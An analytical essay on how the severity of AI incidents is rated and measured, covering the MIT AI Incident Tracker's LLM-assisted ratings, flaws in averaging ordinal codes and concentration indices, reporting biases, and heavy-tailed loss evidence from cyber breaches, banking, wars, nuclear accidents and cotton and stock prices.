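The MIT AI Incident Tracker currently covers about 1,600 incidents, all taken from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

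MIT FutureTech, which publishes the tracker, gave thresholds for the ten original categories in a survey of experts. The table shows three categories with countable thresholds.

| Rating | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | none to minor injuries | under $10,000 | no breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | up to 1,000 people |
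| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

Levels 2, 3 and 4 each span a factor of 100 in financial loss, so losses of $1.1 million and $99 million receive the same rating. A loss of $50 billion fits no level in this version. Thompson closes this gap in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* by extending level 4 to $100 billion.

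In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) assigns level 3 to both a single death and a loss of $1 million, but does not claim that a level means the same amount of harm in every category. Averaging levels across categories would require that assumption.

### How a language model assigns the ratings

Mylius built the tracker's classification tool, which originally used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in two steps. The model first summarised the reports of an incident and listed the harms. It then rated the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on wording, such as harm to civil rights, than in those with countable thresholds.

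A two-level rating error corresponds to a large difference in dollars. Suppose the model rates one negligible incident in 100 two levels too high, and an analyst converts each rating into the lowest loss at that level. These errors add $10,000 to the mean loss per incident, which is more than any negligible incident costs.

The company Arcola AI now runs the classification software. According to the taxonomy page, the software agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other, and an article is to follow. However, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* states that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation. According to both pages, voluntary reporting biases the sample, and patterns in the data are only indicative.

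*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* provides some evidence from a related task, in which a language model and several people judged whether incidents matched a monitoring question. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, kappa averaged 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For harm from chatbots, the averages were 0.81 and 0.68. The comparison is a rough check because there were only a few pairs of raters, and it gives little reason to treat human ratings as a precise standard.

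### Ratings of 1,498 incidents

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, September 2026) analyses the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, which cover 1,498 incidents. Of these, 567 involve malicious actors, 314 involve failures or limitations of AI systems, and 243 involve discrimination or toxic content. Each incident has 30 ratings, for a total of 44,940, because each of the ten original types of harm is rated along three pathways: direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater inferred from the description. The paper mentions fields for the number of people affected but none for the amount of money lost.

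For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1, and only 10 are rated 5. Under the survey's thresholds, those ten would each have cost at least $100 billion, or $1 trillion together. The mean direct loss would then be at least about $668 million per incident, even if the other 1,488 had cost nothing. Ten AI incidents of that size are hard to believe, so probably either the tracker uses lower thresholds than the survey or the model gave the top rating too often.

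The 1,166 ratings of 1 ("negligible") do not necessarily represent small losses, because that rating includes incidents with no reported financial harm. The average rating therefore depends on how many such incidents the database contains.

The paper summarises each pathway with the AIH score from *AI Harmonics*, which aims to compare severity without assigning numerical distances to the levels. It plots the rank of each level against the cumulative share of incidents and takes the area under the curve. The export uses six values, from 0 to 5, and an incident with rating r adds a strip of average height (2r + 1)/12. The score is therefore

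AIH = (2 × mean rating + 1)/12.

The AIH score ranks types of harm exactly as an average of the labels would if the levels were equally spaced. For direct harm, malicious content has the highest score, 0.3588, which corresponds to a mean rating of 1.65. Financial harm has a score of 0.3063, or a mean of 1.34, and environmental harm has 0.2499, or a mean of almost exactly 1. If the database gained another 1,498 incidents without any financial harm, the mean financial rating would fall from 1.34 to 1.17, even though the financial losses already recorded would be unchanged.

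Rankings also differ between data sources. *AI Harmonics* used incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and found the highest concentration for political and physical harms. In the MIT data, direct harm to democracy ranks sixth of ten and direct physical harm seventh.

### Why the concentration indices are not tail estimates

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei also calculate two indices that combine the pathways. For each type of harm they build a table with one row for each level from 1 to 5 and one column for each pathway. Each cell holds the number of incidents with that rating. The first index, the relative distance-Gini, divides each column by its mean and then measures how far apart the rows are:

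R = (1/(2 × 3 × 5²)) × the sum of the distances between all ordered pairs of rows.

Environmental harm ranks first at 0.4612, followed by damage to infrastructure at 0.4592, and malicious content ranks last at 0.3592. A reader could easily infer that environmental harm from AI has a few catastrophes in its tail.

Suppose every incident has a rating of 1 on all three pathways. After the division, one row contains three fives and the other four rows contain zeros. The full row is 5√3, or 8.66, away from each of the others, and it appears in eight ordered pairs. The index is therefore 8 × 8.66/150, or 0.4619, almost the same as the value for environmental harm. Environmental harm ranks first because almost no incident in the database caused it. In an older version of the tracker, MIT reported only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1.

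The index would also be 0.4619 if every incident were rated 5, because the formula treats all pairs of rows alike and ignores the order of the levels. It would stay the same if every level-5 incident became a thousand times worse. The tables contain no amounts of harm, so they cannot be used to estimate a tail index. The second index, a normalised volume-Gini, uses the same tables and has the same limitation.

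Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value does not by itself indicate greater severity or importance, but suggest that the indices may help identify types of harm that need closer attention. For environmental harm, a high value reflects a mild record.

### A precise average of codes

The Gaussian interval works well for a mean rating. Ratings from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of at most 2, so with 1,498 independent ratings the margin of error is at most 1.96 × 2/√1,498, or about 0.10. Changing one rating from 1 to 5 moves the mean by less than 0.003, so no single incident can change the mean much.

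But the interval is for the mean of the codes, and the mean amount of harm can move in the opposite direction. Suppose a database records 1,000 incidents in each of two years, and the lowest level represents 1 unit of harm, with each level above it representing ten times as much as the one below.

| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at level 1 | 600 | 780 |
| Level 2 | 300 | 150 |
| Level 3 | 100 | 50 |
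| Level 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Level 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean rating | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| Gaussian interval for the mean rating | 1.46 to 1.54 | 1.27 to 1.36 |
| Mean harm in units | 13.6 | 72.3 |

The intervals for the two mean ratings do not overlap, so a dashboard would show a statistically significant improvement from year A to year B. But the incidents in year B caused more than five times as much harm as those in year A, and 69% of year B's harm came from its five incidents at level 5. Year B has more harm than year A whenever each step up the scale multiplies harm by more than about 2.8. If each step multiplies harm by 100, which is close to the steps between MIT's financial levels, the incidents in year B caused about 500 times as much harm as those in year A.

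Collecting more incidents would narrow both intervals and make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Replacing the codes with powers of ten would rank the years correctly here, but only because the example assumes that every level-5 incident does 10,000 units of harm. In a real database with a heavy tail, incidents at the top level could differ in harm by orders of magnitude.

### Severity weights for self-driving incidents

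The self-driving study by Abraham and colleagues shows how much can depend on a few ratings. They weighted incidents from 1 (negligible) to 50 (severe), using a modified version of a road-crash injury scale. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were negligible, 39 minor and 3 substantial, so 96% were in the two lowest levels. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the faint upward trend in the weighted total (p = 0.078) may reflect a shift towards higher-impact incidents, even though the number of incidents has stayed stable.

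The ratings came from the tracker's assessment of national-security impact, which is a poor measure of injury. The crash that killed a Tesla driver in May 2016 and the Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 were not rated severe. The three incidents rated substantial were a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian, an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend a standard crash-severity scale.

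The monthly weighted total rises by 0.011 a month over 128 months, but changing two of the 75 ratings, those for the fatal crashes, would reverse the trend. Both crashes happened in the first half of that period, so giving each a weight of 50 would lower the slope by about 0.017. The total would then fall by about 0.006 a month.

### Which incidents reach the record

Journalists' interest affects every severity measure that relies on news reports. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, and allowing for reporting delays of up to six months did not raise it above 0.199. After Cruise suspended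 its operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's data fell almost to zero. The database's measure rose slightly over the same period because the press covered Cruise heavily.

The bias also varies between companies. Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. An incident at a small company elsewhere may have to be much worse to receive the same attention. Comparing mean severity between the two kinds of company would then partly measure how newsworthy each is.

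Companies' own reports do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with filings to the US securities regulator, the SEC, and found that companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%). In an earlier study they cite, Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies disclosed the specific incident in later filings in only 1.3% of cases. Filings mention general types of risk more often. They covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

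American companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at Amazon or Apple may be too small to meet that standard. The disclosure threshold would then rise with company size, which would distort severity comparisons in a predictable way. Suppose two companies have the same distribution of losses, which in millions of dollars follows the running example (minimum 1, α = 1.5), and each discloses only losses above 1% of its annual revenue. The company with revenue of $500 million would disclose losses above $5 million, with a mean of $15 million, while the company with revenue of $400 billion would disclose losses above $4 billion, with a mean of $12 billion.

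*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds in several legal reporting duties. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The European Union's rules for computer failures in finance, known as DORA, include a threshold of €100,000 and others for the number of clients, the duration and the countries affected. The EU AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without a numerical threshold that a developer could measure.

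If losses in millions of dollars follow the running example, only about one incident in 32,000 exceeds $1 billion. Those incidents account for about 3% of all harm, and their mean loss is $3 billion, compared with $3 million for all incidents. An authority that received only these reports would calculate a mean a thousand times too high and miss most of the harm. Adding such reports to a database drawn from the press would change its mean severity even if the incidents themselves had not changed.

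Thresholds for single incidents also miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues cite a case in which users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, without the consent of the people shown. They estimate that a single image might have a severity of 2 or 3, while the whole episode reaches 4 or 5. The AI Incident Database counts the episode as one incident. If it listed every image separately, the total harm would be the same, but the number of incidents would rise by thousands and mean severity would fall sharply.

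Even when counted as a single episode, the Grok case did not reach level 4 in any category under the numerical descriptions that Gomez and colleagues used. It scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. On its taxonomy page, MIT acknowledges a related limit: its ratings of individual incidents do not capture diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers.

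### Whether to count the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (The Record, November 2026) reported that the FBI held North Korea responsible. Futurism reported the same month that Binance, citing its own investigation, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

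How much AI contributed is in dispute. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post (November 2026) quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who argued that the tool belonged to Binance, that it was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. A database that includes every event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm could count the theft, but one limited to harms that would not have happened without AI might leave it out, because the attackers could perhaps have found another way in.

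The theft happened after the June export, but the same 1,498 incidents show what is at stake. If their mean loss is m, adding the theft gives a new mean of

(1,498m + $6.3 billion)/1,499,

which is about $4.2 million higher, unless m is itself very large. Attributing only a tenth of the loss to AI would add about $420,000 instead. By contrast, a disputed scam that cost $10,000 would add less than $7, so arguments about AI's role matter to the mean only when the loss is enormous.

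The Gaussian interval does not account for uncertainty about whether the theft belongs in the data. If the other losses are small by comparison, including the theft gives a standard error of about $4.2 million and a margin of error of about $8.2 million. Excluding it gives a much lower mean and a much narrower interval.

The same $6.3 billion loss would barely change a mean rating. It is level 4 under the survey's thresholds, so adding it to the 1,498 incidents would raise the mean direct financial rating by about 0.002.

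## Evidence from other losses and from models of AI risk

AI incident records contain few loss amounts, so an analyst who wants a tail index for AI harm has to take one from another kind of loss or derive one from a model. Cyber losses are the usual choice because they also come from software failure and abuse, and researchers have data on thousands of them. Published estimates range from a tail index of 0.09, which implies an infinite mean, to a lognormal distribution, whose moments are all finite. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how many small losses they included in the fit.

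### Records lost in data breaches

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 mostly American data breaches between 2000 and November 2008. It measures each breach by the number of personal identities exposed, such as credit card or social security numbers. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. If that power law continued without limit, both the mean and the variance would be infinite.

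The tail index was about the same for businesses, universities, governments and medical institutions. Maillart and Sornette suggest that its value comes from the sizes of organisations. The largest breaches grew as S^1.3, where S is the organisation's number of employees. Organisation sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1, so S^1.3 has an index of about 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is close to the observed 0.7. On this account, breaches have a heavy tail because a few organisations hold a very large share of the data. The variance of any single organisation's losses is finite, since it cannot lose more identities than it holds.

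Maillart and Sornette also calculate that cumulative losses grow like time to the power 1.4 and conclude that privacy is becoming increasingly insecure. But with a tail index below 1, cumulative losses grow this way even if breaches become neither more frequent nor more severe.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, arrived at a different distribution, the lognormal. They fitted more than 20 distributions to the sizes of all 2,253 American breaches in their data, which ran from 2005 to September 2015, and only the lognormal passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (p = 0.21). They also found no increase in breach size over the decade, although the yearly averages seemed to rise after 2013.

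The two results conflict less than they seem to. A test on all breaches mostly checks the middle of the distribution, where Maillart and Sornette never claimed a power law. Edwards and colleagues describe the earlier power-law tail as indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal. Their fit is also weakest for breaches of more than a million records, the range that matters most for the mean. The p-value of 0.21 is probably too high, because they estimated the parameters from the same data they used for the test, which pulls the fitted curve towards the data.

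In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) studied 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 identities between January 2005 and September 2017. They found that the size distribution of hacks had developed a heavier tail. The estimated tail index was between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007. For hacks since 2014, it was 0.35 above thresholds of 25,000 and 100,000 identities, and 0.40 above a million. Accidental disclosures and lost devices showed no such trend. Edwards and colleagues had found no trend in malicious breaches, but their data ended two years earlier and their category included dishonest insiders and payment card fraud.

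A power law with an upper limit fitted these hacks significantly better than an unlimited one, and as well as a lognormal. To forecast losses, Wheatley and colleagues chose an index of 0.35, a minimum of 10,000 identities and a maximum of 10 billion, which together imply a mean of about 43 million identities per hack. Raising the maximum to 100 billion would raise the mean to about 190 million, so the mean depends heavily on a limit that the researchers had to assume.

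### From identities to money

A tail index for identities is not a tail index for dollars. Suppose a breach of V identities costs kV^g. Then

P(cost > x) = P(V > (x/k)^(1/g)),

which falls like x^(−α/g) if V has tail index α. The index for money is therefore α/g. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of g. One is 0.76, from breaches of up to about 100,000 identities, and the other is 0.3, from data that include larger ones. Cost rises less than proportionally in both cases, perhaps because criminals need a long time to exploit a very large haul.

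| Tail index for identities | Tail index for money if g = 1 | if g = 0.76 | if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.2 |

In the first row, the same breaches give results ranging from an infinite mean to a finite variance. Edwards and colleagues show how the choice of cost formula changes a forecast. At a flat cost of $201 per record, their model forecast American losses of between $8.9 billion and $179 billion over the following three years. When cost grew as the number of records to the power of 0.76, the range was $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion.

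The conversion also assumes that cost depends mainly on the number of identities. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found no clear relationship between the two across industries and types of event, so recorded dollar losses are a better guide than converted ones.

### Cyber losses in dollars

The largest source of dollar amounts for cyber losses is a commercial database from Advisen, which covers 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, more than 80% of them at American organisations. Shevchenko and colleagues found a loss amount for only 4,667 events, or 3.5%, so cyber researchers also work with a small and probably unrepresentative fraction of events.

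They fitted a lognormal to these losses, with a median of $0.108 million and a mean of $16.8 million. This is the wide lognormal for which a reliable average would take millions of records. The fitted mean is higher than the average of the 4,667 recorded losses, which is about $10.8 million, calculated from the averages for each type of event.

The fit can be checked against the proportions of large losses that Shevchenko and colleagues report.

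| Loss above | Recorded losses | Fitted lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 15% | 18% |
| $10 million | 5% | 7.7% |
| $100 million | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| $1 billion | 0.17% | 0.20% |

The lognormal and a power law both fit the largest losses well. Between $10 million and $1 billion, the recorded proportion of losses above a given size falls by a factor of about 29 as that size rises by a factor of 100, which gives a tail index of about 0.73. The same calculation from $100 million upwards gives 0.92. Only about eight losses exceed $1 billion, so the 95% interval around 0.92 is wide, from roughly 0.6 to 1.2, and is consistent with either a finite or an infinite mean.

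The two models give different probabilities for losses larger than any yet recorded. If the power law with an index of 0.73 continues beyond $1 billion, a loss above $100 billion is seven or eight times as likely as under the lognormal. The lognormal has a finite mean, but 62% of that mean comes from losses above $1 billion, so it is hardly better supported by data. Under the lognormal, the worst 0.5% of losses would account for 73% of all harm in the long run. They account for about half in the recorded data, which suggests that the database does not yet include its expected share of extreme losses.

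More recent losses suggest the same. Of the 135 attacks on decentralised finance in the first half of 2026, about 34 cost more than $2.6 million and two cost $285 million or more. Those figures imply a tail index of roughly 0.6, but the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two attacks. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a conventional exchange, in late October 2026 was more than 20 times as large as either of those attacks.

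### Why some estimates are below 0.4

Two papers by overlapping teams report much heavier tails in the Advisen data. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022) estimates a tail index for each industry. The maximum-likelihood estimates range from 0.09 to 0.38, and all imply infinite means.

The paper uses both α and its reciprocal ξ, so a reader has to check which one the estimates refer to. An α of 0.09 means an infinite mean, while a ξ of 0.09 would mean an α of about 11 and a finite variance. For the information industry, the estimate is 0.09 and the smallest loss is $1. If 0.09 is α, the average natural logarithm of the losses is 1/0.09, or about 11.1, which corresponds to a loss of about $67,000. The median loss was $37,740, which is close enough to confirm that the estimates are values of α.

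However, they are not estimates of the tail, because the formula starts from the smallest loss in each industry and fits a single power law to everything from a $1 loss upwards. In the information industry, this power law is fitted to the ordinary losses and badly overestimates the extreme ones. With α = 0.09 and a minimum of $1, about 13% of losses, or about 90 of the industry's 668, would exceed $5 billion, but the largest was $5 billion.

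The analysis by Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* has a similar problem. They conclude that cyber losses "are of the infinite mean type", with Hill estimates mostly below 0.5. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to each of 14 types of event, using the lowest threshold at which a test did not reject the model. For eight types, that meant including every loss. Some of those eight had few losses, such as 39 for errors in electronic processing, and a test on so few has little power to reject the model.

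Peters and colleagues also question the largest losses, which are the most informative for the tail index but the least reliable. Losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and a company may never pay the full amount that a court awards. They therefore tried a version of the Hill estimator that leaves out a chosen number of the largest losses and corrects for their absence. The estimates still varied with the number left out, and so did the insurance premiums calculated from them.

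An index of 0.7 to 0.9 describes dollar losses between $10 million and $1 billion fairly well. Whether the same index holds above $1 billion is unknown. The estimates below 0.4 should carry little weight because they describe how small and medium losses vary.

### Banks, conflicts and nuclear accidents

Banks must hold capital against operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and system failures. *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks reported to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. Generalised Pareto fits for eight lines of business gave ξ between 0.85 and 1.39, or tail indices between 0.72 and 1.18. Six of the eight fits implied an infinite mean. *Infinite-Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) cautioned that such estimates can arise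 from pooling different kinds of losses.

Incomplete coverage is a problem here too. Wheatley and colleagues compare two databases of operational losses. One contains nearly $70 billion of losses from data breaches alone, while the other, which depends on voluntary reports, contains only $4.2 billion of operational losses of all kinds between 2012 and 2017.

For deaths in terrorist attacks, Clauset and colleagues estimated a tail index of 1.4 ± 0.2, which suggests a finite mean and an infinite variance. They could not rule out a lognormal distribution, as with nearly all their data sets. Wars have a heavier tail, with lower estimates of the index. Taleb and Cirillo estimated 0.63 for armed conflicts over two thousand years, and Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, found 0.53 for wars between states since 1823.

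Clauset also calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend towards fewer large wars. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) disagreed in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, finding evidence that wars became less deadly after the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers with two centuries of data on wars have not settled this question, so a few quiet years in an AI incident database are very weak evidence about the tail of its severity distribution.

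Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that the median cost of a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the tail of the cost distribution grew heavier, with a tail index between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost almost five times as much as the other 173 accidents in the data combined. The researchers suspect that such disasters come from a separate runaway process, in which case a power law fitted to smaller accidents would underestimate them. Two disasters of that size are too few to test this.

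*Underwriting the Agent Economy* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same industry. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body for peer inspections and shared incident data, backed by a mutual insurer, and serious incidents became much rarer. This fall in frequency is compatible with a very heavy tail in the severity of the accidents that still happen.

### What insurers say about AI losses

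*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, contains some of the few figures about AI itself. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of frontier AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its usage index grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The report warns that the data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different kinds of incidents.

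The report also argues that the worst losses are rising. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements from Google's AI search feature had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The report predicts that lawsuits over deaths will settle for millions or tens of millions.

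Worst losses can rise without the tail becoming heavier, simply because there are more incidents. If incidents double each year and their severity follows the running example (minimum 1, α = 1.5), the worst incident of the year typically becomes about 2.5 times as large in two years, because it is the largest of four times as many. The report's examples differ by far more than that, but they are a handful of selected cases, and some of the amounts are claims or expected settlements.

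The report concludes that the loss distribution for AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control extreme risks, but it does not estimate a tail index. Its main argument is that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers of AI models, so a defect in one model could harm thousands of companies at once.

Concentration makes severity more variable, but it does not necessarily produce a power law. Suppose an ordinary incident costs 1 unit, and one incident in 10,000 is a provider failure that costs 10,000 companies 1 unit each. The mean is then about 2, half of it from provider failures, and the variance is finite, with a standard deviation of about 100. About 90% of samples of 1,000 incidents would include no provider failures and would average 1. The sample average is therefore unreliable, as it is with infinite variance, even though the largest possible loss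 is known.

The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. These companies could profit from greater demand for AI insurance and from the government backstops that the report discusses. Academics and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed, though only the lead author takes responsibility for all the claims. The commercial interest is a reason to want independent data, although it does not make the figures wrong, and the report openly states their weaknesses.

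The report's largest figures come from scenarios. In one, a disaster causes about $100 billion of direct damage and could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover and companies stopped adopting AI. For comparison, the report puts American losses at tens of billions of dollars for the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update disabled computers worldwide, and at about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks.

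A scenario without a probability provides no information about the tail index. Even with probabilities, the estimate would be fragile, because few experts could defend a probability as small as 0.1% to within a factor of three. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of an AI incident costing more than $10 billion at 1%, and the chance of one costing more than $100 billion at 0.1%. The implied tail index is 1. If they changed the second figure to 0.3%, the index would be about 0.5, and with 0.03% it would be about 1.5.

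### Models that derive a heavy tail

Some researchers have tried to deduce the shape of the tail from general assumptions about AI. In February 2025, Perrier proposed a mixture model, in which most losses follow an ordinary distribution and a share w follow a generalised Pareto distribution with shape ξ. The mean of the squares is then

E[X²] = (1 − w) E[X² | ordinary] + w E[X² | extreme].

If ξ is 1/2 or more, the last term is infinite for any positive w, however small, and so is the variance.

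The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on an assumption about ξ, and nothing in the model shows that extreme AI losses have a ξ of 1/2 or more. Infinite variance also doesn't always matter in practice. If w is one in a million, a database of 1,600 incidents has about a 0.16% chance of containing even one extreme loss. Its average would describe the ordinary losses well but provide no information about the extreme ones.

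Perrier put forward a more ambitious argument in March 2025, based on thresholds. Many systems behave well until some control parameter θ, such as the number of interacting agents, approaches a critical value θ*. Suppose the loss grows without limit near that value, like c|θ − θ*|^(−g), and that θ varies from incident to incident with a positive density f at θ*. For large x,

P(loss > x) = P(|θ − θ*| < (c/x)^(1/g)) ≈ 2f(θ*) (c/x)^(1/g).

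This is a power law with α = 1/g, so the variance is infinite when g is 1/2 or more. The control parameter itself can have an ordinary distribution.

In a simple cascade, each failing AI agent causes R further failures on average, and the expected total number of failures is 1/(1 − R), which grows without limit as R approaches 1. If R varies uniformly between 0 and 1 from one incident to the next, the chance that the expected total exceeds x is 1/x, so α is 1 and the mean is infinite. But if engineers can keep R below 0.95, the power law stops at an expected total of 20.

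The argument fails if the loss stays finite at the threshold. Suppose the loss is instead k(θ − θ*)^d once θ has passed θ*. The tail of the loss then depends on how far θ can go beyond θ*. If θ has a power-law tail with index a, the loss has a power-law tail with index a/d. If θ has an exponential tail, all the moments of the loss are finite, and if θ has a maximum, so does the loss. A sudden jump in harm at a threshold is therefore not enough to produce infinite variance. Someone would have to show that losses near a real threshold grow quickly enough over a wide enough range, and no one has measured g for any AI system.

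Carpenter and co-authors model AI losses with a compound Poisson model, a standard tool in insurance. It draws the number of incidents in a period from a Poisson distribution, draws a severity for each from a chosen loss law, and adds up the severities. When severities are heavy-tailed and x is large, the chance that the total exceeds x is approximately the expected number of incidents multiplied by the chance that a single incident's severity exceeds x. The tail of the total therefore comes from the loss law the modeller chose.

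The choice of loss distribution matters even when two distributions are similar for ordinary incidents. A lognormal can have the same median (1.59) and mean (3) as the Pareto distribution in the running example. But at 1,000 incidents a year, the Pareto produces a loss above 1,000 about once in 32 years, while the lognormal produces one about once in 180,000 years. A table of simulated yearly losses can therefore look precise and still depend almost entirely on which distribution was chosen.

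The Poisson assumption also rules out clusters of incidents with a common cause. Wheatley and colleagues found that counts of hacks varied two to three and a half times as much as they would under a Poisson distribution. If a few providers supply most AI systems, incidents may cluster even more.

### Choosing a substitute

The best substitute for AI incident data depends on how the AI system causes harm. Cyber losses are a close match when an AI agent breaks into computers or leaks customer data, because the harm depends on what the victim holds. They are a poor match for a crash by a self-driving car, which can usually injure only the people nearby. Wars have some of the heaviest tails on record, but they escalate through the decisions of governments and armies, so their tail index is of little use for either kind of AI incident.

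The substitute also has to use the right unit. The conversion from identities to dollars shows that the same set of breaches can have an infinite mean by one measure and a finite variance by another. An index for deaths cannot replace an index for money, and an insurer's payments will have a lighter tail than the losses of everyone affected.

All these data are weaker evidence because of their age. The index for hacks fell from about 0.65 to 0.35 in roughly a decade. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, and argues that models based on past losses will lag behind. Even an excellent estimate from 2020 may describe a time when agents could do very little harm.

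The hardest requirement to meet concerns what counts as one incident. Most cyber records list losses company by company, so a single software failure that hits a thousand companies can appear as a thousand moderate losses. Shevchenko and colleagues' data include a category for breaches and identity theft that affected many companies or people at once. It contains only 11 of the 4,667 losses, but they average $469 million, about 43 times the average for the whole data set. For a defect in a widely used AI model, those 11 losses are probably more relevant than the other 4,656, but they are far too few for a reliable tail index.

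## How harm data differ from market returns

Infinite-variance stable laws are best known from finance, where researchers have tested them on market prices since the 1960s. Far more data exist for market prices than for cyber losses or AI incidents. The market evidence has mostly been against the stable model, but not all of the reasons apply to harm.

### Cotton prices and company shares

In 1900 Louis Bachelier modelled price changes as independent normal variables. Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, rejected this model for cotton. As he included more days of data, the mean square of the daily price changes kept varying erratically, as one would expect if the variance were infinite.

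Mandelbrot worked with log returns, the logarithm of the later price minus the logarithm of the earlier one. For small changes, a log return is close to the percentage change. He plotted the tails of daily cotton returns from 1900 to 1905, daily cotton returns from 1944 to 1958 and monthly cotton returns from 1880 to 1940. On logarithmic axes, all the curves had nearly the shape of a symmetric stable law with α = 1.7. They differed mainly by a sideways shift, which corresponds to a change of scale.

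In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, Fama (1965) applied the stable-law model to daily returns of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Three methods of estimating α gave averages between 1.73 and 1.94, and Fama concluded that the returns follow stable laws with α slightly below 2.

The estimates are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. One method used the gap between two percentiles of the returns. If the gap is R₁ for daily returns and Rₙ for n-day returns, a stable law implies Rₙ = n^(1/α) R₁, so

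α = ln n/(ln Rₙ − ln R₁).

This method gave an average α of 1.93, but nine of the 30 companies had estimates above 2, the maximum for a stable law. The method also has to detect a very small effect. With α = 1.93, 16-day returns are spread 4.2 times as widely as daily returns, compared with 4 times for independent normal returns. Normal returns with a correlation of only about 0.06 between consecutive days would also give 4.2. Fama recognised that dependence biases the method, but found no evidence of important dependence in the sample.

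### Why daily and monthly returns should share one α

A month's log return is the sum of about 21 daily log returns. If the daily returns are independent and stable, the monthly return has the same α and β and a larger scale. With α = 1.7 the scale grows by a factor of 21^(1/1.7), or about 6.0, compared with 4.6 for normal returns. Under the stable model, the distribution of returns therefore has the same shape over every interval, as the distribution of Mandelbrot's cotton price changes appeared to.

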